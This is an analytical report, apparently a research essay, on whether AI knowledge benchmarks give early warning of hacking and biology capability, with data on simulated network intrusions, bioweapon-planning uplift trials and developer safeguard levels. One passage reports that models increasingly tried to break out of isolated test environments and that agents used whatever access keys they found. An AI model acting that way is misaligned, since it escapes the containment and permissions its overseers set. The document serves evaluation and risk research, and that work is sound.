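Some of the apparent jump between late 2025 and spring 2026 may come from a higher token limit, which allows more retries. In the April 2026 evaluation, the institute let models use up to 50 million tokens on each attempt at the practitioner and expert levels. That was 20 times the 2.5 million limit in the elicitation tests it had described in December.

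Even within a single test, the date when models crossed the expert level depends on the threshold used. Models first succeeded on an expert-level task in 2025, but they did not succeed on half of these tasks until later. In December 2025 the institute still described models as just beginning to complete expert-level tasks, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had reached 73%.

### What better elicitation added

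In one experiment, the institute kept the model fixed and improved only the software around it, which researchers call a scaffold. A scaffold gives the model its instructions, passes its commands to the computer and returns the output. The team spent two weeks changing the tool for running commands, the instructions and the way the agent organised long tasks. The new instructions included descriptions of common attack patterns.

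The new scaffold raised the success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. It also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that the unoptimised one needed. AISI ran one scaffold 15 times and the other 10 times, which is enough to make a fluke unlikely.

Apprentice scores rose by about 41 points in two years, or 1.7 points a month. At that pace, a 10-point gain takes about six months of model progress. An evaluator who used the older scaffold could therefore have recorded a crossing date half a year late and overstated the lead of knowledge over execution by the same amount. Multiple-choice questions need no scaffold, so the only comparable source of delay in the knowledge date is the time a model gets to reason.

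It is less clear how far the 10-point gain would carry over to other tasks. The institute writes that performance improved on its "development set", the tasks a team uses while adjusting its software, but the chart's caption describes the development tasks as a separate set. If the team measured the gain on the tasks it had used for tuning, the figure is probably somewhat too high for new tasks.

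Scaffolds also matter outside cybersecurity. On SWE-bench, a public test of software engineering, the institute found that the best external scaffold raised the success rate by almost 40% in late 2024 compared with a minimal one. The advantage had shrunk by late 2025, but the institute can't tell whether newer models depend less on scaffolds or the test has too few difficult problems left to show a difference.

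### Whole attacks on simulated networks

At the end of 2025, models still seemed some way from carrying out an end-to-end intrusion. The trends report describes a cyber range on which the attacker has to find nine flags in sequence, and it gives results for the first three. The institute tested each flag in isolation, so a model could attempt a later flag without finding the earlier ones. Models increasingly found the first flag, which was the easiest of the three, but most attempts at the second and third failed even with this help.

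Results on the 32-step corporate range, "The Last Ones", improved over the following months. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. In April, Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. In May, the institute reported that a newer version of the same model finished it in six of ten.

An average of 16 steps out of 32 was a poor guide to how close models were to finishing. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, a model with that average would complete about one attempt in five. But the last ten steps take an expert more than half the total time and are probably harder, so models were further from finishing than the average implied. Even so, a stronger model completed all 32 steps within about two months.

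The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* explains that the May result came from the latest checkpoint, a version of the model saved at a particular point in training, which Anthropic had also given to its partners. The rise from three to six in a month does not establish that capability doubled, because with ten attempts each, a difference at least this large would occur more than a third of the time even if both versions had the same true success rate.

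The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", the seven-step attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the corporate range in three of ten attempts. By May 2026, two companies had models that could complete the corporate range, so the first result probably did not depend on a peculiarity of one model.

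The Decoder's description of the institute's tests as saturated fits the self-contained tasks but not the ranges. The best model still failed four in ten attempts on one range and seven in ten on the other, so the ranges can still show improvement, at least in how reliably models finish.

Later results show that progress on single tasks doesn't immediately carry over to long attacks. In July 2026, AISI reported on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The model matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but only the older Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the ranges. AISI concluded that the model trailed the frontier by four to seven months. The lower figure evidently applies to the narrow tasks and the higher one to the ranges, so the model was about three months further behind on long attacks than on narrow tasks.

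The gap between performance on individual tasks and on end-to-end scenarios was wider still for Reflection's Beam model. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, includes an outside evaluation by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for hacking ability. Beam succeeded on 43% to 60% of individual tasks across categories that included exploiting software flaws, attacking networks and evading detection. It completed none of the end-to-end scenarios, even though Claude Mythos Preview had finished a 32-step attack half a year earlier.

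Leads can be measured in cybersecurity because the end-to-end result has a date. The table below measures them to April 2026, when the institute first reported a completed run on the corporate range. Where a test's date is uncertain, the table gives the range or minimum lead that the evidence allows. First successes in the December report again came no later than October 2025, the report's cut-off for models.

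| Earlier mark | Date of crossing | Time until the first completed 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 75% on WMDP cyber questions | By August 2025 | At least 7 months |
| 90% on WMDP cyber questions | By April 2026 | 0 months or more |
| Half of apprentice tasks | By October 2025 | At least 6 months |
| First expert-level task | April to October 2025 | 6 to 12 months |

The WMDP rows cover only one developer's models. Another company's model may have passed 90% earlier, which would make the lead longer than zero. The expert-task row has firmer dates because the same institute ran both tests, but both are execution tests. The expert tasks still gave more practical warning than the knowledge questions, since the first success on an expert-level task came at least half a year before the first completed attack.

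All of these leads are shorter than the 19 months or more between expert biology answers and plasmid design in the institute's biology series, though the comparison is loose because the marks aren't equivalent. A plausible reason for the difference is that developers can have a model practise hacking on a computer thousands of times and check each result automatically. The same is true of ordinary programming, which supplies much of the skill. Such practice is harder to arrange for much of biology.

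### The time horizon

AISI also summarises models' results on its self-contained tasks as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, the horizon grew from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour in mid-2025. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling about every eight months. It called this an upper bound, so the doubling time might be shorter.

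In February 2026 the AI Security Institute produced a new doubling-time estimate of 4.7 months. It published this figure in May, together with results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that were well above both trends. The institute says it is unclear whether these two models mark the start of a new, faster trend. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and almost sixfold if it doubles every 4.7 months.

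The two estimates exaggerate how suddenly progress sped up, because the newer one covers only the period since late 2024, while the data behind the older one go back to early 2023. Slow progress early on followed by faster progress later would produce both figures even if the pace didn't change between November and February, because the early models count only toward the older estimate.

The two estimates may also use different success rates. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the newer estimate uses an 80% success rate, whereas the December trends report used 50%. This probably affects the doubling times less than it seems. If the chance of success falls along a curve of the same shape for every model as tasks get longer (on a logarithmic scale), the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and both double at the same rate. The doubling times would differ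 only if success fell more steeply or more gradually with task length in newer models.

The time a task takes humans may not measure its difficulty for a model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* shows that some models solved a larger share of hard Cybench challenges than medium ones, although these labels are based on how long human competitors took. An individual task can therefore be much easier or harder for a model than its length implies. Averaging over many tasks reduces this problem, but the longest tasks are usually the fewest, and they largely determine the horizon of the newest models.

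### What faster doubling does to a lead time

Doubling times fit directly into the earlier formula, in which the lead equals the gap in difficulty divided by the growth rate. If the gap is measured in doublings of task length, then

lead time = number of doublings × doubling time

A change from 8 months to 4.7 cuts every such lead by 41%:

| Gap between the two marks | Lead at 8 months per doubling | Lead at 4.7 months per doubling |
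|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 8 months | 5 months |
| 2 doublings | 16 months | 9 months |
| 3 doublings | 24 months | 14 months |
| 4.3 doublings (1 hour to 20 hours) | 35 months | 20 months |

Suppose a government agency had measured a 24-month lead at the old rate and started preparing when models passed the knowledge threshold. If, a year later, the doubling time fell to 4.7 months, models would already be halfway to the capability and would cover the rest in seven months. The capability would arrive after 19 months, five months before the agency expected it.

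As before, this assumes that one ability determines scores on both tests. If progress speeds up only on execution, the formula still gives the remaining time once models have passed the knowledge mark. But where models have not yet reached the mark on either test, they could reach the execution mark first.

The last row of the table can be roughly checked against events. In mid-2025, the 50% horizon was a little over an hour, and the institute estimates that the 32-step range would take a human expert about 20 hours. If the horizon doubled every eight months, models would finish a task of that length half the time by about mid-2028, or by early 2027 if it doubled every 4.7 months. The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in six runs out of ten in May 2026.

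Taken at face value, that implies a doubling time of about two and a half months. Using the institute's other estimate, that the range takes an expert 14 hours, the implied time is closer to three months. Neither figure is a reliable measure of the trend, because a model can use up to 100 million tokens on the range, 40 times the limit for the institute's horizon estimates, and a chain of 32 moderately difficult steps may be easier for a model than one continuous 20-hour problem. Still, someone who had used either published trend to predict when a model would first complete a range would have expected it much too late.

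The institute limits its conclusion to the direction and rough speed of progress. Help Net Security quotes it as saying that the evidence doesn't show how the rate will change, when models will reach particular capability levels or how they would perform "against defended enterprise systems". Speaking from the attacker's side, Slater similarly tells Axios that current tests measure only the "bare bones fundamentals". Irregular and others have begun to release tests with more realistic goals, such as running code on a remote machine, gaining higher access rights and reaching a restricted part of a network.

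### Intrusions outside tests

AI agents have also taken part in attacks on real organisations. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding agent to do much of the work in a spying campaign, with people choosing the targets, and that a few of the intrusions succeeded. No model finished the institute's corporate range alone until months later, so the end-to-end scores understated how useful agents already were to attackers who directed them. By July 2026, according to Axios, models were getting better at trying to break out of the isolated environments in which companies test them, and Slater described agents that used whatever access keys they could find. These accounts show that agents can act against real systems, but they don't give a success rate to compare with test scores.

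## Do models that know more also do more?

Crossing dates are scarce and often uncertain, but two other kinds of evidence don't depend on them. Researchers can compare many models at a single point in time to see whether those with higher knowledge scores also complete more tasks. They can also change what a model knows and test whether its abilities change.

If knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for carrying out tasks, some models with high knowledge scores should perform the tasks well and others poorly, while models with low knowledge scores should all perform poorly.

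### Four open models on hacking tests

Meta tested Code World Model, its 32-billion-parameter programming model, against three other open models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives their scores on WMDP's cyber questions and on three agentic tests. In the agentic tests, each model had a command line and Python, and made ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at each challenge.

| Model | WMDP cyber | Cybench challenges solved | Exploit-writing challenges solved | Steps completed on Hack The Box |
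|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 of 40 | 1 of 12 | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 of 40 | 2 of 12 | 53.7% |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 of 40 | 1 of 12 | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 of 40 | 2 of 12 | 41.9% |

The models' order on Cybench is almost the reverse of their order on knowledge. Llama 4 Maverick leads gpt-oss-120b by nine points on WMDP, well outside the margin of error of about two points for each model, but gpt-oss-120b solved four more Cybench challenges. Maverick's clear lead in knowledge therefore brought no visible advantage, though the Cybench difference could easily be chance and doesn't show that knowledge hurts performance. Refusals don't explain the reversal, because gpt-oss-120b was the model that sometimes described a strategy without carrying it out, and it would probably have scored even higher on Cybench if it hadn't.

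On Hack The Box, a training platform with deliberately vulnerable machines, the two models that knew more did complete more of the steps, about 54% compared with about 41% for the other two. None of the models fully took over any of the ten machines. But Meta's team told the agents what kinds of flaw were present and which steps to complete. When an agent failed a step, the team gave it the correct output and let it try the next one. This help removed most of the planning and recovery from errors, which made each step more like a test question.

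Meta's exploit-writing challenges are private and mostly require the agent to get its own code running on a remote machine. The agents tended to lose track of long sequences, guess when they should have used debugging tools, and fail to go beyond widely documented techniques. A multiple-choice test would not reveal the first two problems.

Four models are too few for a firm conclusion. Even if knowledge and execution were unrelated, the two most knowledgeable models would take the top two places on a given execution test one time in six.

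### A larger comparison, and why its correlations mislead

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models from seven developers. The lab ran three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which makes 21 configurations. It tested the security knowledge of every configuration with CyberMetric, SecEval, SecBench and OpsEval. These tests cover ordinary professional knowledge, such as standards and network security, so unlike WMDP they are not tests of hazardous knowledge.

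The lab measured execution on Cybench and on its own suite, PACEBench. PACEBench tasks involve single machines with known flaws, networks where only some machines are vulnerable, a chained attack across two networks, and targets behind firewalls. An agent passes a task if it succeeds in at least one of five attempts.

A rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree on the order of the models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The lab's published scores give these values:

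| Knowledge test | Correlation with Cybench | Correlation with PACEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four security tests | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro (general academic questions) | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| WMDP biology questions | 0.80 | 0.77 |

WMDP's biology questions (last row) predict success at hacking nearly as well as the security tests do on Cybench, and just as well on PACEBench, although knowing about biological viruses does not help anyone break into a server. The first row is therefore not strong evidence that models need security knowledge to hack.

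A third factor, general capability, raises both scores. Statisticians call this problem confounding. A developer with more computing power, better data and better training methods produces a model that is better at almost everything, including biology questions and hacking.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how strong this factor is. They collected scores on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and calculated the single dimension along which the models differed most. That dimension accounted for 71% of the variation in scores among 26 chat models and 78% among 27 base models, which have not had the further training that makes a chatbot. They then correlated each safety benchmark with this dimension, scoring every benchmark so that higher meant safer. Measures of weaponization risk correlated negatively, so hazardous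 knowledge rose with general capability. The models in that study are now old, but Shanghai AI Lab's scores from a year later fit the same pattern.

Security knowledge may contribute to performance on cyber tasks beyond what general capability explains. After controlling for general capability, using MMLU-Pro as a proxy, security knowledge still has a correlation of 0.58 with Cybench and 0.55 with PACEBench. But MMLU-Pro is an imperfect proxy, and many of the 21 configurations belong to the same model families, so they aren't 21 independent cases.

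Even a perfect correlation between knowledge and execution scores would not show that knowledge comes first. If a single ability determined both scores, they would correlate perfectly whichever test was harder, so knowledge could lead or trail execution by, for example, two years.

The spread of scores is more informative than the correlation. Sixteen of the 21 configurations scored between 88% and 95% on CyberMetric, but those 16 solved from 2.5% to 25% of Cybench and scored from 0% to 41.7% on PACEBench. Nearly all the models had the textbook knowledge, and it didn't explain most of the variation in what they could do.

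No configuration scored low on knowledge but high on tasks, which fits the other half of the expected pattern. Configurations that averaged below 83% on the security tests solved at most 10% of Cybench. We would expect this if knowledge is a prerequisite, but also if the weaker models were worse at everything.

Shanghai AI Lab argues that as attacks become more realistic, the limiting factor shifts from knowledge to applied reasoning. Its results on the chained attack support this. No model finished the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B completed the early stages but stalled when they had to use what they had gained to reach the next target.

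### Biology questions and biology tasks

Shanghai AI Lab also ran biology tests with expert baselines, and the results show how many models had passed each baseline by July 2025. In BioLP-Bench, a model must find the one mistake in a laboratory protocol that would ruin the experiment and ignore harmless changes. The lab used the original multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA.

| Test | Expert baseline | Configurations above it | Best score |
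|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 60.5% | 21 of 21 | 87.7% |
| BioLP-Bench | 38.4% | 2 of 21 | 45.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 79.0% | 0 of 21 | 76.9% |

The snapshot is consistent with the order in the UK institute's series, in which models passed experts on general questions before they did on troubleshooting. But all three tests consist of questions, so the snapshot provides no evidence about whether models can carry out tasks. The baselines also come from different groups of experts, and the WMDP baseline is based on only two people.

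Once models pass the expert baseline on WMDP, their exact scores don't predict well how they troubleshoot. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored 83% on the biology questions, but on BioLP-Bench Llama scored 3.6% and Claude 44.6%. Across all 21 configurations, the WMDP biology score correlates at 0.66 with BioLP-Bench and 0.74 with ProtocolQA, both lower than its correlation with Cybench, a hacking test.

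Meta's results are similar. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b both scored 86% on WMDP's biology questions. On BioLP-Bench they scored 15.9% and 25.0%, a difference well outside the margins of error. Code World Model had the lowest WMDP score of the four models compared, 78.1%, but the second-highest BioLP-Bench score, 17.7%.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* has the best comparison for tasks in which the model acts. Reflection tested Beam and 12 other open models on four sets of questions and on two agentic ABC-Bench tasks that involve designing DNA on a computer. One of the question sets, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers practical work with pathogens of biosecurity concern.

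| Test | Type | Beam's score | Beam's rank among 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Questions | 61% | 1st |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | Questions | 52% | Joint 3rd |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Questions | 48.5% | 8th |
| World Class Bio | Questions | 37.9% | 8th |
| Fragment design | Agentic | 82.1% | 11th |
| DNA-order screening | Agentic | 27.9% | 11th |

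Beam ranked highest on the pathogen test, which has the questions closest to dangerous work, but near the bottom on both agentic tasks. An evaluator who had seen only the pathogen test would have expected Beam to lead on the design tasks too. However, the top five models on that test scored within one percentage point of each other.

Unlike Beam, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 did well on both knowledge and execution. Kimi K3 had the best scores on molecular biology and World Class Bio, and also on the screening task. GLM-5.2 had the best virology score and completed every fragment design attempt.

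Beam's low ranks on agentic tasks seem to reflect inconsistency more than inability. Reflection gave each model three attempts at each of ten DNA sequences. Beam designed valid fragments for every sequence at least once, as did ten other models, but it failed five of its 28 completed attempts, one of them by refusing. The other two attempts ran out of time after Beam repeatedly called a tool with the wrong arguments, and Reflection excluded them from the score.

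The screening task shows the same thing more clearly. If only the best of the three attempts at each sequence counts, Beam's score rises from 27.9% to 51.6% and its rank from 11th to fifth. Knowledge scores may predict what a model can do on a good attempt better than they predict how often it will succeed. This is only a hypothesis, since it rests on one model and two tasks with ten sequences each. The difference matters because someone who can run an agent many times and check the results needs only one good attempt.

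### The same model with and without reasoning

Comparisons between models can't separate knowledge from everything else that differs between them. A cleaner comparison tests a single model with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off, which some models allow. The switch doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so the stored facts stay the same.

Shanghai AI Lab ran three models both ways. In each cell below, the score without reasoning comes first.

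| Model | Security questions | Cybench | WMDP biology | ProtocolQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79.9% → 78.3% | 0% → 5% | 77.0% → 78.6% | 29.6% → 52.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.4% → 84.1% | 5% → 17.5% | 82.9% → 83.4% | 46.3% → 63.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.3% → 86.6% | 20% → 22.5% | 86.3% → 87.1% | 63.0% → 73.2% |

Reasoning changed the knowledge scores by less than two points in either direction, but it raised ProtocolQA scores by 10 to 23 points. Cybench scores also rose, but each model attempted each of the 40 challenges only once, and the largest gain was from two challenges solved to seven. On PACEBench, reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score from 0% to 10% and did not change the scores of Qwen3-8B or Claude.

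This is the clearest sign in any of these comparisons that practical scores can rise without new knowledge. Anyone who tracked only the WMDP biology score would have missed a large improvement in troubleshooting. Developers introduced reasoning models when WMDP biology scores were already high, and some of the later gains in execution probably came from those models and would have happened even if knowledge scores had not risen first.

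The result may not carry over to WMDP's cyber questions, because reasoning should also help with the many that involve code.

### Taking knowledge away

Removing knowledge is a more direct test of whether it is necessary. One way to remove it is unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. When Li and colleagues tried this on two open models, Zephyr-7B's biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, and Yi-34B's fell from 76.3% to 30.9%. Corrected for guessing, Zephyr's score fell from about 54% to 6%, and Yi's from about 68% to 8%. Scores on the 122 private questions fell similarly.

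Li and colleagues tested these models only with questions, so their experiment shows that developers can lower a knowledge score, but not that a lower score makes a model less able to act. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that at most a few hundred steps of further training can consistently undo existing unlearning methods, which suggests that these methods hide knowledge more than they erase it. An agentic test of an unlearned model would therefore also be hard to interpret, because a model that completed a task might be using knowledge that no longer showed in its answers.

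O'Brien and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the knowledge out of the training data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered text, and the others on text with most documents on dual-use biology removed. The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect terms. The strictest version discarded all of these, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version passed some of them to a small language model, which classified them as documents to keep or discard.

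The filtered models scored low on WMDP's biology questions and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods. Their resistance to retraining makes it much more likely that they really lacked the knowledge.

Then the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, and found that the filtered models could use it. A low closed-book score therefore doesn't show what a model can do when it has access to documents. This also holds for unfiltered models. In Meta's tests, a tool for searching scientific papers sharply raised scores on questions about the papers' contents.

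To find out whether knowledge is a true prerequisite for execution, researchers would have to give filtered models agentic tasks, with and without documents. Assuming that an unfiltered model of the same size completes the tasks, the possible results would mean different things:

| If this is true | Filtered model, no documents | Filtered model, documents supplied |
|---|---|---|
| The model must have learned the facts in training | Fails | Fails |
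| The model needs the facts but can look them up | Fails | Succeeds |
| The tested facts are not needed | Succeeds | Succeeds |

O'Brien and colleagues' results fit the middle row, but only for answering questions. They left out the training that turns a model into a chatbot or agent, because all their tests were single questions. So their experiment, like the unlearning experiment, doesn't establish that removing hazardous knowledge stops a model from carrying out tasks.

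Running the same models as agents would probably not settle the question either. The team stopped training the unfiltered model when it reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions, which corresponds to knowing a third of the answers and guessing the rest. A model that weak would probably fail a task such as plasmid design with or without filtered training data. The experiment needs a much stronger pair of models, one filtered and one unfiltered. It also needs control tasks that require the same planning and tool use but none of the removed knowledge, because the filters deliberately erred toward removing too much and may have removed ordinary biology as well.

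If the middle row also holds for agentic tasks, an agent would need the relevant knowledge to succeed but would not need to have it stored. A closed-book test would then be a poor early signal for any agent with internet access, since the agent could begin to succeed while its score was still low.

Beam offers a loose parallel in cybersecurity. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection excluded offensive hacking material, such as exploit collections and malware source code, from Beam's training data. Beam still solved nine of 14 easy hacking challenges and about half of 21 medium ones in a private suite of 50. This is weak evidence that models can learn to hack without such material, perhaps by learning ordinary programming. But Reflection didn't train an unfiltered version for comparison or test Beam's cyber knowledge, so it is unclear how much of that knowledge the exclusion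 removed.

### Giving an agent the answer

The opposite experiment gives agents the knowledge and checks whether they can then carry out the task. Shanghai AI Lab did this with the nine single-flaw tasks in PACEBench, giving agents either a general description of the flaw or a detailed account of how to exploit it. The detailed account usually helped, so the agents' failures were partly due to missing knowledge.

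It was not the whole reason. Nearly every model failed on two of the nine flaws even with the full account, and some models succeeded with the short description after failing with the long one. Agents also did worse when the lab took a flaw they could already exploit and placed it on a network among sound machines. They spent their effort on targets that had no weakness, or failed to tell the vulnerable service from the others.

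## Whether the scores have worked as a warning

A score is useful as a warning only if crossing a threshold leaves enough time to build safeguards before the danger arrives. The developer has to set that threshold before testing, since anyone who picks one afterwards can fit it to the result. There should also be few false alarms (harmless models that cross the threshold) and few misses (dangerous models that stay below it).

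SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues that wrongly clearing a dangerous model (a miss) is much worse than wrongly restricting a harmless one (a false alarm). Suppose the chance that a model is dangerous is p, and that safeguards would prevent the harm. Adding them is worthwhile when p times the harm from a miss exceeds (1 − p) times the harm from a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as harmful, a developer should add safeguards whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%, so a warning can be worth heeding even if it is wrong most of the time.

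### The lead times side by side

The table below lists the crossing dates for both fields. "Not by" means no tested model had reached the mark by that date.

| Field | Knowledge mark | Execution mark | Lead time | How sure the dates are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Expert average on the UK institute's open questions, early 2024 | Expert average on DNA fragment design and robot programming, by May 2025 | At most 16 months | Execution may have come earlier, and many experts scored near zero |
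| Biology | Same | More beginners finish the core laboratory tasks with a model's help, not by August 2025 | At least 17 months | The trial could have missed a real effect |
| Biology | Same | End-to-end plasmid design, not by October 2025 | At least 19 months | The institute gives no pass mark |
| Biology | Same | OpenAI's marks on protein and virus prediction, not by September 2026 | At least 30 months | The marks are provisional, with no human scores |
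| Biology | 54% on open-ended ProtocolQA, not by September 2026 | Fragment design and robot programming, by May 2025 | −16 months or lower | The questions may be faulty and don't cover hazards |
| Cyber | 75% on WMDP's cyber questions, by August 2025 | First completed 32-step attack, April 2026 | At least 7 months | Execution date firm, knowledge date from one developer |
| Cyber | 90% on the same questions, by April 2026 | Same | 0 months or more | Same |
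| Cyber | 75% on the same questions, by August 2025 | Half of Cybench, April 2026 | At least 7 months | Grok models only |
| Cyber | 75% on the same questions, after early 2024 | First apprentice-level hacking tasks, by late 2023 | Below zero | Direction fairly sure, size unknown |

The lead times range from −16 months or lower to 30 months or more, a spread of at least 46 months. No row has two firm dates, so each lead time is only a minimum, a maximum or a direction, and an average would be meaningless.

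The nine rows also contain far fewer than nine independent cases. Four share one knowledge date, which comes from one test by one institute. Two share the date for fragment design and robot programming, and all four cyber rows depend on WMDP. No model has passed the ProtocolQA mark, so models have crossed the knowledge mark on only two question sets, one in each field. Those two are not fully independent either, because the same few companies built most of the models and improved them at nearly everything at once.

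The Cybench row would change if it included other developers' models. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench in February 2026, given 30 attempts at each challenge. That was two months before xAI reported 53% for Grok 4.20. Other developers' models may also have passed 75% on the knowledge questions before August 2025, so the lead across all developers could be longer or shorter than seven months.

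More testing won't easily fix this. The best score so far passes each mark only once, so a pair of tests yields one lead time, and nobody can repeat the measurement to see whether the gap is steady. The only alternative is to compare different pairs of tests, but even the order in which the two marks were passed varies between pairs.

### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic ranks its safeguards in AI Safety Levels (ASL). The third level, ASL-3, is for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It adds filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, and released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

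Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the company had not determined that Opus 4 needed the new safeguards and might remove them if further tests showed it didn't. Anthropic's policy requires the safeguards when a model reaches the threshold or when the company can't yet show that the model is far enough below it.

In the system card documenting its tests of the two models, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, which are meant to show that a model falls below a threshold, from rule-in tests, which are meant to show that it has crossed one. Most of the company's tests are rule-out tests. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they require consistent success and typically involve trials with people.

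The results for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 can be set beside those for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, which Anthropic had also released under ASL-2:

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% | Above | Above | Above |
| Agentic virology, task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | Below Sonnet 4 | 55% | 83% |
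| Agentic virology, task 2 | Same | Below Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 72% |
| Planning trial with people | Up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more a significant added risk | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Safeguards | | ASL-2 | ASL-2 | ASL-3 |

The first row is the closest thing in the system card to a pure hazardous-knowledge score. Biosecurity staff at the consultancy Deloitte wrote the 33 questions, and the score is the number of questions a model answers better than human experts. The score did not distinguish the model that received stronger safeguards from the two that didn't. Anthropic considers the test unreliable because people grade the answers by hand, but a developer watching only this score would have seen it fall from 18 to 17.

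The virology test failed in the opposite way. All three models beat the expert average, so a rule requiring extra safeguards at that score would have applied to Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 too. By Anthropic's judgement, both would have been false alarms. The Sonnet 3.7 result could also count as a warning that came one model early.

In the two agentic tasks, the model had to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols for acquiring a virus, and the score reflects five attempts. Opus 4 passed the rule-in mark on one. Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both, which calls for further evaluation under Anthropic's rules. Most of the improvement was in designing DNA sequences on a computer.

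In the planning trial, participants in groups of eight to ten each had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources averaged 25% on Deloitte's grading scheme, those with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Every plan contained critical failures. Anthropic judged the 2.53-fold gain for Opus 4 too close to 2.8 to rule the danger out. That was sensible, because the ratio would have reached 2.8 if the internet group had averaged 22.5%, and the average of such a small group can easily vary by that much.

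The upper (rule-in) mark in this trial makes less sense. It was five times the internet group's score, which Ho and Berg point out would be 125%. If the scale stops at 100%, no model could have reached that mark, because the largest possible gain over this group was fourfold. The system card doesn't give the top of the scale or explain where the marks came from.

The agentic tasks and the trial with people therefore separated Opus 4 most clearly from the other Claude models. Biosecurity specialists who questioned the models at length also found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the process, though it still made serious errors. Anthropic based its decision on these same results, so the table shows which tests influenced the company but can't show whether the decision was right.

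The case also suggests that work on safeguards has to start before a model needs them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company started to implement the standard when Sonnet 3.7, its newest model, didn't yet require it. Opus 4 came out only three months after Sonnet 3.7. The safeguards included more than 100 security controls and classifiers that check questions and answers as the model runs, so some of the work probably began before Sonnet 3.7 came out. If Anthropic had waited for a rule-in result before starting, it would have had to delay Opus 4 or release it without the safeguards.

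Few other companies could have made the decision on similar evidence. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven developers, lists only Anthropic as having run a trial that measured how much a model helps people. OpenAI and Meta had each run a written trial with an earlier model, so the comparison probably counts only recent models.

### OpenAI's ratings in biology and cyber

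OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. In biology, a model rated High could give novices substantial help in creating known threats, and one rated Critical could enable experts to develop new ones. In April 2025 the company said its models were close to being able to help novices this way, and in July it began applying the High rating as a precaution. When GPT-5 came out in August, OpenAI still said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Like Anthropic, it acted because it couldn't rule out the danger, and it relied more on its judgement of incomplete evidence than on any single score.

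Nobody can yet say whether these two precautionary steps were false alarms. The laboratory trial with 153 novices, from the same summer, doesn't settle the question, because it could easily have missed a real benefit and neither company's threshold required a detectable effect in such a trial. Counting false alarms and misses requires some later way to find out whether the danger was real, and biology has had only this trial.

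The two cyber ratings are easier to assess because they can be compared with dated results. OpenAI first applied its High cyber rating in February 2026, two months before the UK institute reported the first completed 32-step attack. It applied Critical in September, five months after that report. If xAI's models are a guide, a warning threshold of 75% on WMDP's cyber questions would have been reached at least five months before the High rating. A 90% threshold would have been reached about two months after it, and nobody could have known in advance which threshold to use.

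The clearest candidate for a missed warning is also in cyber. The spying campaign in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent became public in November 2025, three months before OpenAI's first High rating for cyber. Anthropic ran cyber tests, but as of February 2026 its policy had no formal capability threshold for cyber at any safety level, so no score could have triggered a required safeguard.

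### What replaced the tests when models passed them

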